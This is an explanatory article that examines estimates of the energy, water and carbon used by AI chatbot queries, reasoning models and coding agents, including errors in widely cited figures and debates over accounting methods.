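Tests of a single open model, Llama 3.1 70B, show how large the effect can be. ML.ENERGY, a benchmark that imitates a busy service, measured a median of 0.04 Wh for replies averaging 361 tokens. AI Energy Score, which runs one request at a time, measured an average of 1.72 Wh before Microsoft's adjustment. Both used H100 chips. Hugging Face ran the model on a server with eight older A100 chips and measured 4.91 Wh for a 25-token reply. All three figures may be accurate for the machines that produced them.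 The first is the best guide to a popular chatbot, and the others are closer to what a researcher uses when running a large model alone. The roughly 4 Wh per request that de Vries cited for an open model called BLOOM is also closer to the researcher's case, because BLOOM's server handled only 558 requests an hour and did not batch them.

The highest recent estimates for commercial chatbots also depend on an assumption about how many requests share a server. *How Hungry is AI?* (Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues, 2025) multiplied commercial services' response times by an estimated share of a server's power, assuming that eight requests shared each server. For a short prompt with a 300-token reply, it estimated 0.42 Wh for GPT-4o, 7.0 Wh for OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and 23.8 Wh for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. For 10,000 tokens of input and a 1,500-token reply, the estimates were 1.8, 39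 and 34 Wh.

Jegham and colleagues assumed that each server processes eight requests at once, because the services reply quickly, which suggested small batches. When they tested this assumption, going from four requests to eight cut GPT-4o's energy by about 45%, and going from eight to sixteen cut it by another 43%. Microsoft's simulation assumes fully loaded machines and gives 10.6 Wh for DeepSeek-R1, even with replies of around 5,000 tokens. Neither team could see how many requests the companies process together.

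Hardware can matter more than the size of the model. Jegham and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o mini used almost 20% more energy than the larger GPT-4o on long prompts, because it seemed to run on older A100 chips. The result depends on that inference, which they based on the model's slow responses. Newer chips have continued to lower energy use. Oviedo and colleagues cite tests in which Nvidia's B200 did about three times as much work as an H100, though it also draws more power. They also cite an estimate that the B200's generation of chips does 47–82% more computing per watt.

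OpenAI's own figure is 0.34 Wh, which Sam Altman gave for "the average query" in June 2025. David Mytton, who writes about data-centre energy, welcomed a number to compare with outside estimates but found "plenty of things missing" (Mytton, in *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*). Altman did not explain whether "average" meant the mean, or whether the figure included reasoning models and images. OpenAI's *Environmental Impact of AI* (2025), a web page updated in June 2026, attributes the 3 Wh claims to "speculation and outdated assumptions". That criticism of the 3 Wh figure is fair, but de Vries showed how he reached it and cited his sources, which Altman did not do for his own figure.

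Bahi counts five independent estimates for the standard models in popular chatbots and finds that they agree within a factor of 1.8. This agreement makes 3 Wh very unlikely for a short text query, but it is weaker than it appears. Google's 0.24 Wh is a kind of median and OpenAI's 0.34 Wh is an unspecified kind of average, and the two measures can differ widely. In Microsoft's simulation, the mean is about 0.56 Wh and the median is 0.31 Wh. Epoch AI's 0.3 Wh would fall to about 0.15 Wh if it used the reply length found in real conversations. Epoch AI and Microsoft also based their 70% power figure partly on the same earlier Microsoft research, so their estimates are not fully independent. Of the five, only Google published a measurement of a commercial service together with its method.

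As estimates of the energy in a chatbot query have fallen, so has the ratio of a query to a Google search, but the search figure is still 0.3 Wh, from 2009. Jegham and colleagues divide 0.42 Wh by 0.30 Wh to conclude that a short GPT-4o query uses about 40% more energy than a search. Oviedo and colleagues use the 0.3 Wh only as a rough historical reference, and think it probably overstates today's searches. Epoch AI notes that a search could now use less energy because computers have improved, or more because Google has added AI to its results. Without a current figure for search, the claim that a query uses about as much energy as a search is no better supported than the earlier claim that it uses ten times as much.

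### When one request sets off many

The figures near 0.3 Wh describe a short written answer. Many people now use AI in ways that take far more computing. Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before they answer, often hidden from the user, and each step consists of tokens that take energy to produce. Bahi's database gives these reference values for 2026:

| Task | Reference value (Wh) | Basis |
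|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | Seven estimates, from 0.16 to 0.99 |
| One image | 1.2 | Three estimates, from 0.63 to 13 |
| Chat about a 10,000-token document | 2.9 | Three estimates, from 2.5 to 6.0 |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 | Ten estimates, from 1.1 to 34 |
| Short video clip | 124 | Measurements of open models |
| One task given to a coding agent | 150 | One analyst's logs |
| One developer's day with coding agents | 2,150 | Analyst estimate |

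The estimates lower in the table rest on less evidence. Nine of the ten estimates for reasoning come from Jegham and colleagues, so the 4.7 Wh figure depends on their assumption about batching. The video figure comes from open models run on known hardware, and commercial services may use more or less energy. Two estimates of the energy used in one coding session differ by a factor of about 15.

Even so, energy use varies much more between tasks than between estimates for a chat query. One video clip uses as much energy as about 365 short answers, and a developer's day with coding agents uses as much as about 6,300. The average American home uses about 28,000 Wh a day, according to Epoch AI. Ten short chat answers would add about 0.01% to that, while the developer's agents would add nearly 8%.

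A small share of heavy requests can therefore account for most of the energy used. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that if 10% of one billion daily queries were long reasoning queries, total use would rise from 0.7 million to 1.7 million kWh a day, and those queries would account for about 60% of the new total.

Agents are harder still to measure, because one instruction can lead to dozens of calls to the model, and the agent resends most of what has happened so far with each call. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) cites data from GitHub Copilot's coding agent, where the median request had 68,000 input tokens and 247 output tokens. In ordinary chat, the median input is about 750 to 1,050 tokens. The model had already processed about 93% of the agent's input, so the system could reuse the stored results instead of recomputing them. That left about 5,000 new input tokens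 per request.

An analyst who multiplies all 68,000 tokens by the energy of a new token will therefore get a result that is far too high. Other errors make estimates too low. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026), a study of coding agents at work, found that the main record of a session undercounted the tokens used by subagents (helpers that an agent gives parts of a job) by a factor of ten, because it included only each subagent's last call. The study also found that stored text made up 94.8% of all tokens, so estimates for agents depend heavily on how much energy they assign to rereading, which estimates for chat could mostly ignore.

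Some estimates for agents still use money as a stand-in for energy, as the 3 Wh figure did. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026), which proposes ways to run agents on cleaner electricity, starts from an outside estimate of 33.8 Wh for one long prompt to OpenAI's GPT-5. To apply this estimate to agents, the paper has to divide the energy between input and output tokens, which it does based on OpenAI's prices. Prices may track computing costs reasonably well, but they also reflect profit margins and business decisions. Any error in the 33.8 Wh estimate would also carry over into every result for agents.

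*Energy use of AI inference*, by Mytton, proposes measuring energy per completed task instead, including retries and the use of other software. *Energy per Successful Goal* (2026) proposes a similar unit. Counting only successes matters because more elaborate agents use more energy but sometimes do better work. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) compared several set-ups on software tasks. The version without agents used the least energy in 11 of 15 combinations of task and hardware, and the version with multiple agents never used the least. But the multi-agent version was the most accurate at finding security flaws, a benefit that an energy figure per query would not show.

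Completed tasks also vary too much to serve as a standard unit, since fixing a typing error and rewriting a program both count as one. For short text chats, energy per query remains a useful measure if the publisher states the length of the reply and what the figure includes. For agents, an estimate needs to specify the task, the number of calls and tokens, how much of the input the system reused and how often the agent failed, but few published figures include these details.

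## Does an AI-written email use a bottle of water?

In September 2024 the Washington Post published an estimate that ChatGPT consumes 519 mL of water, slightly more than a standard bottle, to write one 100-word email. Shaolei Ren, the engineer who made the estimate, had earlier co-written a paper estimating that 10 to 50 answers together used a bottle of water. Most current estimates for an ordinary text request range from about five drops to three tablespoons. The Post's figure was probably far too high even for 2024, and Ren no longer applies it to current systems.

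### A bottle for 10 to 50 answers

Li, Yang, Islam and Ren estimated in *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* that GPT-3 consumed 500 mL of water for roughly 10 to 50 medium-length responses. These responses were 150 to 300 words long, written in reply to a prompt of up to about 800 words. The range was 20 to 50 questions when Ren discussed the first version of the work in The Markup's *The Secret Water Footprint of AI Technology* (2023).

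The calculation starts from electricity. OpenAI had reported that GPT-3 used about 0.4 kWh to generate 100 pages of text, or 4 Wh a page, and Li and colleagues assumed 4 Wh for each response. Microsoft, whose data centres ran GPT-3, had published its PUE and its on-site water rate by location. Its American averages were 1.17 and 0.55 litres per kWh, and American power plants consumed an average of 3.142 litres per kWh:

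water = 4 Wh × (0.55 + 1.17 × 3.142) L/kWh = 16.9 mL

At that rate, a bottle covers about 30 responses. Cooling accounts for 2.2 mL of the total and power plants for the other 14.7 mL, so 87% of the water is off site. The same 4 Wh gives very different results in other places:

| Location | On-site (mL) | Off-site (mL) | Total (mL) | Responses per 500 mL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 0.1 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 70 |
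| Texas | 1.0 | 6.6 | 7.6 | 66 |
| US average | 2.2 | 14.7 | 16.9 | 30 |
| Arizona | 6.5 | 23.4 | 29.9 | 17 |
| Washington state | 3.8 | 43.7 | 47.5 | 11 |

Washington's figure is high because the state relies on hydropower and the paper counts evaporation from reservoirs.

Li and colleagues called their estimate of 4 Wh conservative, citing tests in which Falcon-180B, an open model about the size of GPT-3, used 16 Wh per request. But 4 Wh is more than ten times most recent estimates for a short chatbot answer. It is too high for an ordinary request to a newer commercial service, though it may have been reasonable for GPT-3 on the hardware of its day.

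### A bottle for one email

Fortune's *How much water does AI use* reported the 2024 figure as 519 mL of water for a 100-word email written with GPT-4. The method was similar to the earlier paper's, but the calculation used 140 Wh for the email, 35 times the paper's 4 Wh, for a shorter text. The figures of 519 mL and 140 Wh imply 3.7 litres of water per kWh, slightly less than the paper's American average of 4.2 litres, so the whole increase came from the energy estimate.

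A simple check suggests that 140 Wh was implausible. Masley points out in *I might have found the specific way* that the servers that ran GPT-4 drew about 10 kilowatts. At that rate, one email would have occupied an entire server for 50 seconds, but each server normally handles many requests at once.

The other check, by an OpenAI employee who blogs as hauntsaninja (2025) in *WaPo is very wrong on ChatGPT energy use*, compares the cost of the electricity with what OpenAI charged. At 6 cents per kWh, 140 Wh costs 0.84 cents. OpenAI charged developers between 0.06 and 0.12 cents for 100 words from GPT-4o, so it would have spent $7 to $14 on electricity for every dollar of revenue. The Post's estimate was for GPT-4, an earlier and more expensive model, which weakens the check. GPT-4 cost about six times as much when it launched, but even at that price the electricity would have cost more than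 OpenAI charged.

### Where the 140 Wh may have come from

Ren did not publish the calculation behind the 140 Wh. Andy Masley, a blogger who argues that the public worries too much about AI's water use, tried to infer it from a podcast interview and a later paper by Ren's team.

In the interview, Ren said he had interpolated from small open models, and that writing two emails with GPT-4 could take enough energy to drive a Tesla Model 3 for a mile. Driving a mile takes about 273 Wh, which gives 137 Wh per email. Ren also mentioned Llama-3-70B, a 70-billion-parameter open model. According to the later paper, that model uses 17 Wh to write 500 words, or about 5.1 Wh for a 150-word email. GPT-4 reportedly had 1.8 trillion parameters, about 26 times as many. Multiplying 5.1 Wh by 26 gives 133 Wh, close to the published figure.

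Masley then estimated how much each questionable step would have inflated the result:

| Suspected error | Overstates energy by a factor of |
|---|---|
| Counting all of GPT-4's parameters as active | 6 |
| Scaling up in proportion to length to get from a short reply to 500 words | 1.5 |
| Starting from research tests less efficient than a commercial service | 4 to 20 |
| Describing an estimate for 100 to 200 words as one for 100 words | 1.5 |
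| All four together | 54 to 270 |

The factor of six comes from a leak that described GPT-4 as using only about 280 billion parameters for each token, though OpenAI has never confirmed its design. The factor for length comes from tests on an older Llama model, in which long replies took only about 25% more energy than medium ones. Dividing 140 Wh by the combined factor gives 0.5 to 2.6 Wh, in line with other estimates for models of that size.

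The widest range in the table, 4 to 20, is also the least well supported, because it comes from the comparison by Oviedo and colleagues, which did not include the tests Ren's team used. Masley acknowledges that the errors may overlap, in which case multiplying them exaggerates the total.

In an email quoted in Sentient's *Everyone’s Talking About ChatGPT’s Water Use*, Ren has since attributed the energy estimate to a different source, the mid-2024 version of EcoLogits, a free calculator from a French non-profit. The calculator's output at the time supports him. Science Feedback's *Training and using ChatGPT uses a lot of energy*, which examined a claim from February 2025, found that EcoLogits gave about 55 Wh for one tweet written with GPT-4. If a tweet is about 50 tokens, 100 words would take 130 to 150 Wh.

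EcoLogits also extrapolates from open models. A co-founder told Lucks (2025), in *Ecologits Estimates Resource Consumption of Language Models*, that its developers measure how energy per token rises with the number of parameters. They then apply that relationship to closed models whose size they infer from leaks and cost estimates. Masley was therefore probably right that the figure came from scaling up small models, but if Ren took it from EcoLogits, the four factors do not describe how the error arose.

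### Outdated, or wrong from the start?

Ren told Sentient that the 2024 figure was the best estimate possible with the information then available. He called it "time-specific" and "assumption-based", and said it "should not be used to describe general AI/ChatGPT or today's optimized systems". By 2026, the EcoLogits estimate for an email was 6.11 mL, about 1% of a bottle. Ren attributed the change to new methods and data, and said it was broadly consistent with the 33-fold fall in energy per prompt that Google reported for Gemini.

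The 519 mL estimate was probably already too high when the Post printed it. It fails the server and price checks, which apply to GPT-4 as it ran in 2023 and 2024, so later improvements can't explain the failure. New methods and data explain the lower estimates since then better than a fall in energy use does. OpenAI shares the blame, because it had published nothing that would let an outsider work out GPT-4's energy use.

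In May 2026, Masley reported that Ren had emailed him a current estimate of about 15 mL for an average chatbot request, including about 5 mL at the data centre. Masley's account is the only public source for those two numbers, although Ren's statement to Sentient describes the old estimate in almost the same words. The new total is within the 2023 paper's range of 7 to 48 mL and slightly below its American average, so Ren's estimate is again close to the paper's.

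The estimate may still be high for a short answer. At the 2023 paper's rate for the United States, 10 mL of off-site water corresponds to about 3 Wh of electricity, ten times what most current estimates give for a short text reply. An average that included long documents and reasoning models could reach 3 Wh.

### Five drops and three tablespoons

Google's estimate of 0.26 mL and Mistral's of 45 mL differ in several ways. Elsworth and colleagues calculated Google's figure by multiplying the 0.22 Wh of computing energy used by the median Gemini prompt by 1.15 litres per kWh, the average on-site water use of the data centres that support Google's language models. The power plants that supply the prompt's full 0.24 Wh would use another 0.75 mL at the American average of 3.14 litres per kWh, for a total of about 1 mL.

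Mistral AI's figure of 45 mL is for a 400-token reply from Le Chat. The company did not publish how much of that water went to cooling, electricity or manufacturing, so nobody outside it can calculate a figure comparable to Google's. Mistral also found that impacts rise roughly in proportion to a model's size, but Google did not disclose the size of its models or the length of their replies.

Google compared its 0.26 mL with the 2023 paper's 50 mL, a figure that includes off-site water. Ren accused the company of "hiding the critical information", according to Neowin's *Experts accuse Google of downplaying AI water use*. A like-for-like comparison would use the on-site figure from his paper, which averages 2.2 mL in the United States. Google's number is about an eighth of that, which is still a large difference but much smaller than the "orders of magnitude" in Google's paper. The gap in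 water is smaller than the gap in energy (0.22 Wh for Google against 4 Wh in Ren's paper) because Google's data centres evaporate about twice as much water per kWh as Microsoft's American average.

| Estimate | Water (mL) | Energy (Wh) | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, US average | 16.9 | 4 | GPT-3 response; cooling and power plants |
| Washington Post, 2024 | 519 | 140 | 100-word GPT-4 email; cooling and power plants |
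| Ren, 2026, by Masley's account | about 15 | not given | Average chatbot request; cooling and power plants |
| Mistral AI | 45 | not given | 400-token reply; life cycle, including servers |
| Elsworth and colleagues | 0.26 | 0.24 | Median Gemini text prompt; cooling only |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 0.3 | 0.34 | "Average" query; boundary not given |

Altman's two numbers imply about 0.95 litres of water per kWh. That is close to a typical rate for cooling and well below the American average for power plants, so his figure probably leaves out off-site water too.

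Experts disagree about whether off-site water belongs in the total. Li and colleagues argue that a data centre is accountable for the water used to generate its electricity, as it is for the carbon emitted. They cite a 2024 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory report that describes this water as part of the "true water cost". Jonathan Koomey, a co-author of that report, told WIRED that he increasingly thinks it should not count, because analysts seldom include it for other industries. His objection matters most in comparisons of AI with farms or factories. A comparison of two AI services can include or exclude off-site water, as long as it treats both the same way.

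### Litres for cubic metres

A figure for a single data centre contained a much larger error. In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao wrote that a data centre Google planned in Cerrillos, near Santiago in Chile, could use "more than one thousand times" as much water as the municipality's entire population of about 88,000.

Google's environmental filing gave a maximum of 169 litres a second, or 5,329,584,000 litres a year. Hao compared this with the town's residential use in 2019, which a government document listed as about 5,097,946 litres, giving a ratio of 1,045. But the document had printed "litros" above figures in cubic metres, and a cubic metre is 1,000 litres. Residents had used about 5,097,946,000 litres, so the ratio was 1.045.

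The original figure implied that each resident used only about 0.16 litres of water a day, less than a glass, for all purposes. Masley (2025) noticed this in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use* and guessed that someone had confused the units. Hao (2025) confirmed the error with her Chilean collaborator and took responsibility for not having checked the document's numbers. In the corrected sentence, the data centre "could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos".

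They still disagree about the 169 litres a second. Masley argues that companies apply for enough water to run every machine on the hottest day, then use much less. Google's data centres at The Dalles in Oregon had permission to draw about the same maximum and used roughly 20% of it over a year. If the Chilean site had also used 20% of its maximum, it would have used about a fifth as much water as the town's residents.

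Hao kept the maximum for two reasons. Scientists have not agreed on a discount for unbuilt data centres, so any percentage would be speculation. Companies can also ask for more water later, as Amazon did in Aragon, Spain, where it sought a 48% increase for three existing data centres.

Her wording, "could use", is accurate for a permit. But the comparison is uneven, because it compares a maximum flow, sustained for a whole year, with what residents actually used. Masley's alternative depends on one site in a different climate. A range from about a fifth of the residents' use to slightly more than all of it would have covered both positions.

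Masley also made mistakes. He wrote that Hao was off by a factor of 4,500, but only a factor of 1,000 is an error of fact, and the remaining factor of 4.5 comes from his estimate of likely use. He also calculated that the data centre would add 3% to demand on the wider water system, which serves about 650,000 people. He assumed the centre would use 3.8 million litres a day, which is about 1.4 billion litres a year, or 2.6% of the 54 billion that the system supplied. At the permitted maximum, the share would be nearly 10%.

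Google abandoned the project after a court ordered it to reconsider the effects of climate change on the aquifer, WIRED reported, so no measurement will settle the matter. Companies have built or planned more than a dozen other data centres around Santiago, and Chile is approaching its fifteenth straight year of drought.

### "Consume" and "use"

Hao's other correction concerned a worldwide projection from *Making AI Less "Thirsty"*. The book stated that AI could "consume" 1.1 trillion to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027, half of what the United Kingdom consumes. The paper projects that amount, 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres, as withdrawal, and puts consumption at about 9% of it.

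To make the projection, Li and colleagues took a forecast from de Vries that AI would use 85 to 134 billion kWh in 2027. They assumed a PUE of 1.1 and multiplied the electricity by separate rates for withdrawal and consumption:

| Billion cubic metres in 2027 | Withdrawal | Consumption |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre cooling | 0.11–0.16 | 0.09–0.14 |
| Power plants | 4.10–6.46 | 0.29–0.46 |
| Total | 4.2–6.6 | 0.38–0.60 |

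Power plants account for nearly all the withdrawal. The paper states both totals, but its abstract gives only the larger one, with the comparison to the United Kingdom. Li and colleagues explain in an appendix that they compared withdrawals because their source for national figures did not include consumption.

Hao changed "consume" to "use", described the water as "predominantly fresh", and specified that the comparison is with water withdrawn in the United Kingdom. She added that the total includes water used to generate electricity. The sentence is now correct, but "use" can mean either withdrawal or consumption, and a reader who doesn't know the difference may still think the water is gone.

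The earlier passage had also stressed that data centres often need drinking water, which could lead readers to assume that all the projected water was drinkable. Masley put the drinkable share at 3%, but he used a projection for all American data centres in 2028 instead of the paper's figure for AI worldwide. The correct row of the table puts cooling water at about 2% of the withdrawal.

The consumption projection may have been too low. De Vries-Gao later estimated AI's water use in 2025 at 312.5 to 764.6 billion litres, according to techyes. The upper end exceeds the 600 billion litres (0.60 billion cubic metres) that Li and colleagues gave as their maximum for 2027.

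### Where the water comes from

Neither the water used per email nor the worldwide total shows whether a particular town has enough water. Ren (2026) told Vermont legislators in *The Power and Water Demand of Data Centers* that "there is no 'national reservoir'". Most data centres that cool with water buy it from a municipal supplier, and the United States has about 50,000 community water systems, more than 90% of them small or medium-sized.

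The water used for cooling and the water used to generate electricity can come from different places. A Harvard study of 472 large American data centres estimated that they use about 300 billion litres of water a year, roughly three-quarters of it to generate their electricity, as the Salata Institute's *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers* (2026) reports. The water used for electricity may come from a river basin far from the data centre. The remaining quarter comes from local supplies, and its effects are most serious in the dry basins of the western and south-central United States. Bloomberg found that more than two-thirds of the data centres built in the country since 2022 are in places where demand for water exceeds supply, according to the Council for the Advancement of Science Writing.

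The same amount of water can look trivial or alarming depending on the comparison. The Lawrence Berkeley laboratory projects that the largest American data centres will consume 60 to 124 billion litres in 2028. Ren noted that this is less than ten days of leakage from the country's public water pipes, but more than Rhode Island's public supply for a year. Fengqi You, an energy systems engineer at Cornell University, told WIRED that data centres' water use is not a nationwide crisis in the near term, but will be "a big problem" in places already short of water.

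Annual totals also don't show how much water a data centre needs on the hottest days, when evaporative cooling uses the most. Engineers measure this with a peaking factor, the highest day's use divided by the average day's. Ren estimates a factor of about 6.5 for one large data centre, the biggest water user in a city of about 70,000 people. If such a site averaged one million litres a day, the city would need capacity to supply 6.5 million on its peak day. He puts the factor at 30 for a planned "zero-water" data centre in Wisconsin, which would use little water over the year but could need a lot on a few days.

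A peaking factor of 6.5 means average use is about 15% of the maximum, close to the 20% at The Dalles. Masley is therefore probably right that a permit greatly overstates a data centre's use over a year. But the maximum is the relevant number for the local water system, which must have enough capacity for the day of highest use. In Newton County, Georgia, a developer asked for 6 million gallons (about 23 million litres) a day, more than the county had available.

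A data centre without enough water can cool its machines with air, but this takes more electricity. Ren quotes an industry estimate that water cooling cuts electricity demand by 25–35% during summer peaks, when the grid is under most strain. Refusing a data centre water can therefore shift the burden from the town's water system to the regional power grid.

Better measurement would settle many of these arguments, but Ren told the science writers' briefing in 2025 that many data centres have no water meter. The Berkeley laboratory's national estimates therefore rely partly on computer simulations. Where records exist, companies and local governments sometimes keep them secret. In 2022, a city in Oregon fought the state's largest newspaper in court for months to avoid revealing how much water Google's data centre used, arguing that the number was a trade secret. After the lawsuit, Google began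 publishing its data centres' water use in its annual sustainability report.

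## What would have happened without the AI?

A figure for the energy, water or carbon of one query is an inventory. It assigns AI a share of a total, such as a power plant's emissions. The consequence of using AI is how much that total changes as a result. If a bus burns 20 litres of diesel carrying 40 passengers, an inventory assigns each passenger half a litre. But if one passenger stays at home, the bus still burns almost 20 litres. Headline writers confuse the two because both have the same units and fit verbs such as "uses", "emits" and "saves".

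Accountants separate a company's emissions inventory from the emissions it claims to have avoided. The GHG Protocol, which writes the greenhouse gas reporting rules that most companies follow, asks for comments on avoided emissions separately from its inventory rules, according to its *Upcoming Scope 2 Public Consultation*. The method in *Toward a Time-Aware Assessment Framework for the Carbon Cost of AI-Enabled Decarbonization* (2026) counts only processes that AI could change, and leaves out anything that would be identical without it. Applying this test consistently lowers estimates of some of the harms that critics attribute to AI and many of the benefits that companies claim for it.

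### Water that evaporates anyway

Li and colleagues' estimate of 47.5 mL for a GPT-3 response in Washington State is mostly evaporation from hydropower reservoirs. Masley calculates that the figure would be about 5.5 mL without that evaporation. The reservoirs lose the same water whether or not a data centre uses the dams' electricity, so a user who skips the query saves almost none of the other 42 mL. Masley also estimates that reservoirs account for about half of the water that American power plants consume per kWh. Leaving reservoirs out would lower the national average from 16.9 to about 9.5 mL per response.

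Counting this water in an inventory is defensible, because many dams exist partly to generate electricity. Over decades, demand for electricity may also give a government a reason to build or keep a dam. But it is a mistake to read 47.5 mL as the amount of water that one more query removes from a river.

The same reasoning makes the query's carbon footprint look worse. River flow limits how much electricity Washington's dams can generate in a year, so when a data centre uses some of it, another customer may have to rely on a gas or coal plant. An analyst who leaves out reservoir evaporation because it would happen without the query can't also credit the query with hydropower's low carbon intensity, since the dams would have generated that electricity without the query too.

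### Who gets credit for clean electricity?

Google's figure of 0.03 g of carbon dioxide for the median Gemini prompt uses market-based accounting. Elsworth and colleagues multiplied the prompt's 0.24 Wh by 94 g per kWh, Google's 2024 average after its clean-energy purchases. The grids that supplied Google's data centres averaged 345 g per kWh.

| | Market-based | Location-based |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon intensity in 2024 | 94 g/kWh | 345 g/kWh |
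| Electricity for one prompt | 0.023 g | 0.083 g |
| Mainly making the hardware | 0.010 g | 0.010 g |
| Total | 0.03 g | 0.09 g |

The location-based figure is nearly three times as high, and the gap is wider for the whole company. Alphabet, Google's parent, reported 15.1 million tonnes from purchased electricity in 2025 by the location-based method and 2.8 million by the market-based one.

The accounting method also affects the trend. Google reported that emissions per prompt fell 44-fold in the year to May 2025, while energy per prompt fell 33-fold. Most of the difference comes from a drop in market-based intensity, from 135 to 94 g per kWh. Location-based intensity fell only from 366 to 345 g per kWh, so by that method emissions per prompt would have fallen about 35-fold.

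The case for market-based accounting is that it rewards companies for paying for clean power. Under location-based accounting, a company whose contract gets a wind farm built reports about the same emissions as a neighbour that does nothing. Google signed agreements for more than 12 gigawatts of new clean energy in 2025, according to *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* (Brandt, 2026).

Luccioni and colleagues want location-based accounting to be mandatory because companies can also lower their market-based emissions by buying certificates, which are tradeable claims to renewable electricity. If the certificate comes from a solar farm that was already running, the company's reported emissions fall but no power plant burns less fuel. Annual accounting also lets a company count midday solar power against electricity it used at night.

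The GHG Protocol has proposed that companies match their clean-energy purchases to their electricity use hour by hour. Trellis' *Google's AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals* reports that Google already buys some hourly certificates, which should encourage steadier sources such as geothermal and nuclear power. But Trellis also reports that the hourly matching proposal received very little support in feedback published in July 2026. For location-based accounting, GHG Protocol (2026) proposed that companies use the most precise free figures for the place and time of their electricity use.

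Neither method measures how much the prompt changed emissions, which would require knowing which power plant ran harder because of it and whether Google's purchases led to clean power that nobody would otherwise have built. On a hypothetical grid that gets half its electricity from dams and half from gas plants emitting 400 g per kWh, the average intensity is 200 g. If only the gas plants can respond to extra demand, the marginal intensity, meaning the emissions from one more kWh, is 400 g. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that carbon accounting for AI uses either average or marginal intensity.

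Google's 2025 emissions drew opposite headlines because the figures behind them covered different emissions. Kate Brandt, the company's sustainability chief, announced a 2% cut in operational emissions on the same day that Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reported record emissions. The 2% cut covers Google's own sites and purchased electricity, after accounting for clean-energy purchases. Electricity use rose 37% and supply-chain emissions rose significantly, according to ESG Today's *Google Cuts Operational Emissions, But Says Moonshot Climate Goals "Getting Harder"*.

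### Could AI cut global emissions by 5 to 10%?

AI companies have often repeated the claim that AI could cut global greenhouse gas emissions by 5 to 10% by 2030. It goes back to one sentence in *Reduce Carbon and Costs with the Power of AI*, a 2021 article from the Boston Consulting Group (BCG). Degot, Duranton and colleagues wrote that "in our experience with clients" AI can reduce emissions by 5 to 10%. They applied this range to global emissions of 53 billion tonnes and got 2.6 to 5.3 billion tonnes "if AI were applied to all emissions". They did not say how many clients they meant or how they had measured the savings.

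Of the two clients the article describes, a steelmaker cut its emissions by 3% and an oil and gas company by 1 to 1.5%. The article points out that the steelmaker had already made its operations more efficient. It predicts cuts of 5 to 10% for the steel industry as a whole, but shows no calculation for this. The oil company's saving of 3,500 to 5,500 tonnes implies total emissions of about 360,000 tonnes, so the percentage probably covers a small part of its business. The article also repeats the estimate behind the "five cars" comparison and presents it as the emissions from training one language model.

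Later versions of the claim sounded more authoritative but added no derivation. *Accelerating Climate Action with AI* (Dannouni, Deutscher and colleagues, 2023) cited the article as "a 2021 BCG study" and added the 2030 deadline. Google commissioned and co-wrote that report, according to BCG's *How AI Can Speedup Climate Action*. A month after the report, Brandt and BCG's global chair introduced the figure with "Research shows" in a Fortune article, *AI could accelerate progress toward the world's climate goals. Here's how* (Brandt and Lesser, 2023). Luccioni and colleagues, who traced the claim to BCG, mistakenly attribute the Fortune sentence to the 2021 article.

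Google repeated the claim in its 2024 environmental report, which also showed that its own emissions had risen 48% since 2019 (The Independent, *Google blames AI for growing emissions that threaten its climate goals*). It used the claim again in an April 2025 policy paper aimed at the European Union, according to *The AI Climate Hoax* (Joshi, 2026), a report published by the campaign group Beyond Fossil Fuels.

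Even a well-documented average from BCG's clients would not support a global figure. Companies that hire consultants to cut emissions are not typical of the world economy, and many emissions come from sources that software can't easily change. According to Luccioni and colleagues, published standards for avoided emissions require, among other things, a reference scenario, or counterfactual. The steelmaker might have achieved part of its 3% with ordinary control software. BCG and Google's report makes AI's contribution harder to judge because it counts "advanced analytics" as AI, and many companies would use those statistical methods anyway.

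The standards also require analysts to account for rebound effects, which occur when greater efficiency makes something cheaper and people then use more of it. The steelmaker's new controls also saved it $40 million. If lower costs led it to sell about 3% more steel, its emissions would return to their original level, although other steelmakers might then sell less. Economists call a rebound Jevons' paradox when the extra use outweighs the saving.

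*From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (2025) argues that cheaper computing can encourage so much extra AI use that total consumption rises. Google's electricity use rose 37% in 2025 even though its prompts had become far more efficient. That is consistent with a rebound effect but doesn't prove one, because demand might have grown anyway and Google's data centres do much besides answer prompts.

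### Do newer estimates pass the test?

In a 2025 analysis more detailed than BCG's, the economist Nicholas Stern and colleagues estimated that by 2035 AI could cut emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year in power, food and transport, while its own electricity use would add 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes, as Changemakr reports. The largest cut in that range is about 10% of current global emissions. Joshi describes the result as a 36% reduction in global emissions, which doesn't fit those figures.

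The largest and least certain saving comes from food. The Digital Insider's *Study finds AI can slash global carbon emissions* attributes 1.8 billion tonnes of the estimate to power, up to 0.6 billion to vehicles and 0.9 to 3.0 billion to plant-based proteins that taste more like meat. More than half of the upper estimate depends on people eating less meat because AI improved the alternatives, but food companies would have improved some of those products without AI. The study also compares AI's benefits with its own electricity use, leaving out any emissions that AI causes by helping other industries grow.

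Another study included the fossil-fuel industry, which can also use AI to raise output. It found that AI would add a net 0.47 to 1.8 billion tonnes a year across 64 scenarios, or 1 to 5% of the energy sector's emissions (Greenberg, in *AI Net Climate Impact Could Be More Negative Than We Thought*). If the renewable and fossil-fuel industries adopted AI at the same rate, the productivity gains in renewables would have to be four to five times as large for emissions to break even, according to Sierra Club's *The Hidden AI Carbon Emissions That Aren't Being Counted*. The study includes emissions that Stern's comparison omits, but it needs a reference scenario just as much, because extra oil from one company adds less to global emissions if other producers then sell less.

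The International Energy Agency (IEA) concluded in April 2025 that the potential savings from AI in the energy sector "far outweigh" the emissions from powering it, if governments and companies create the right conditions. Joshi checked some of the IEA's references and found that one, for a claim that AI could avoid up to half of wasted building materials, led to the website of a construction cost-estimating company, which offered no primary evidence.

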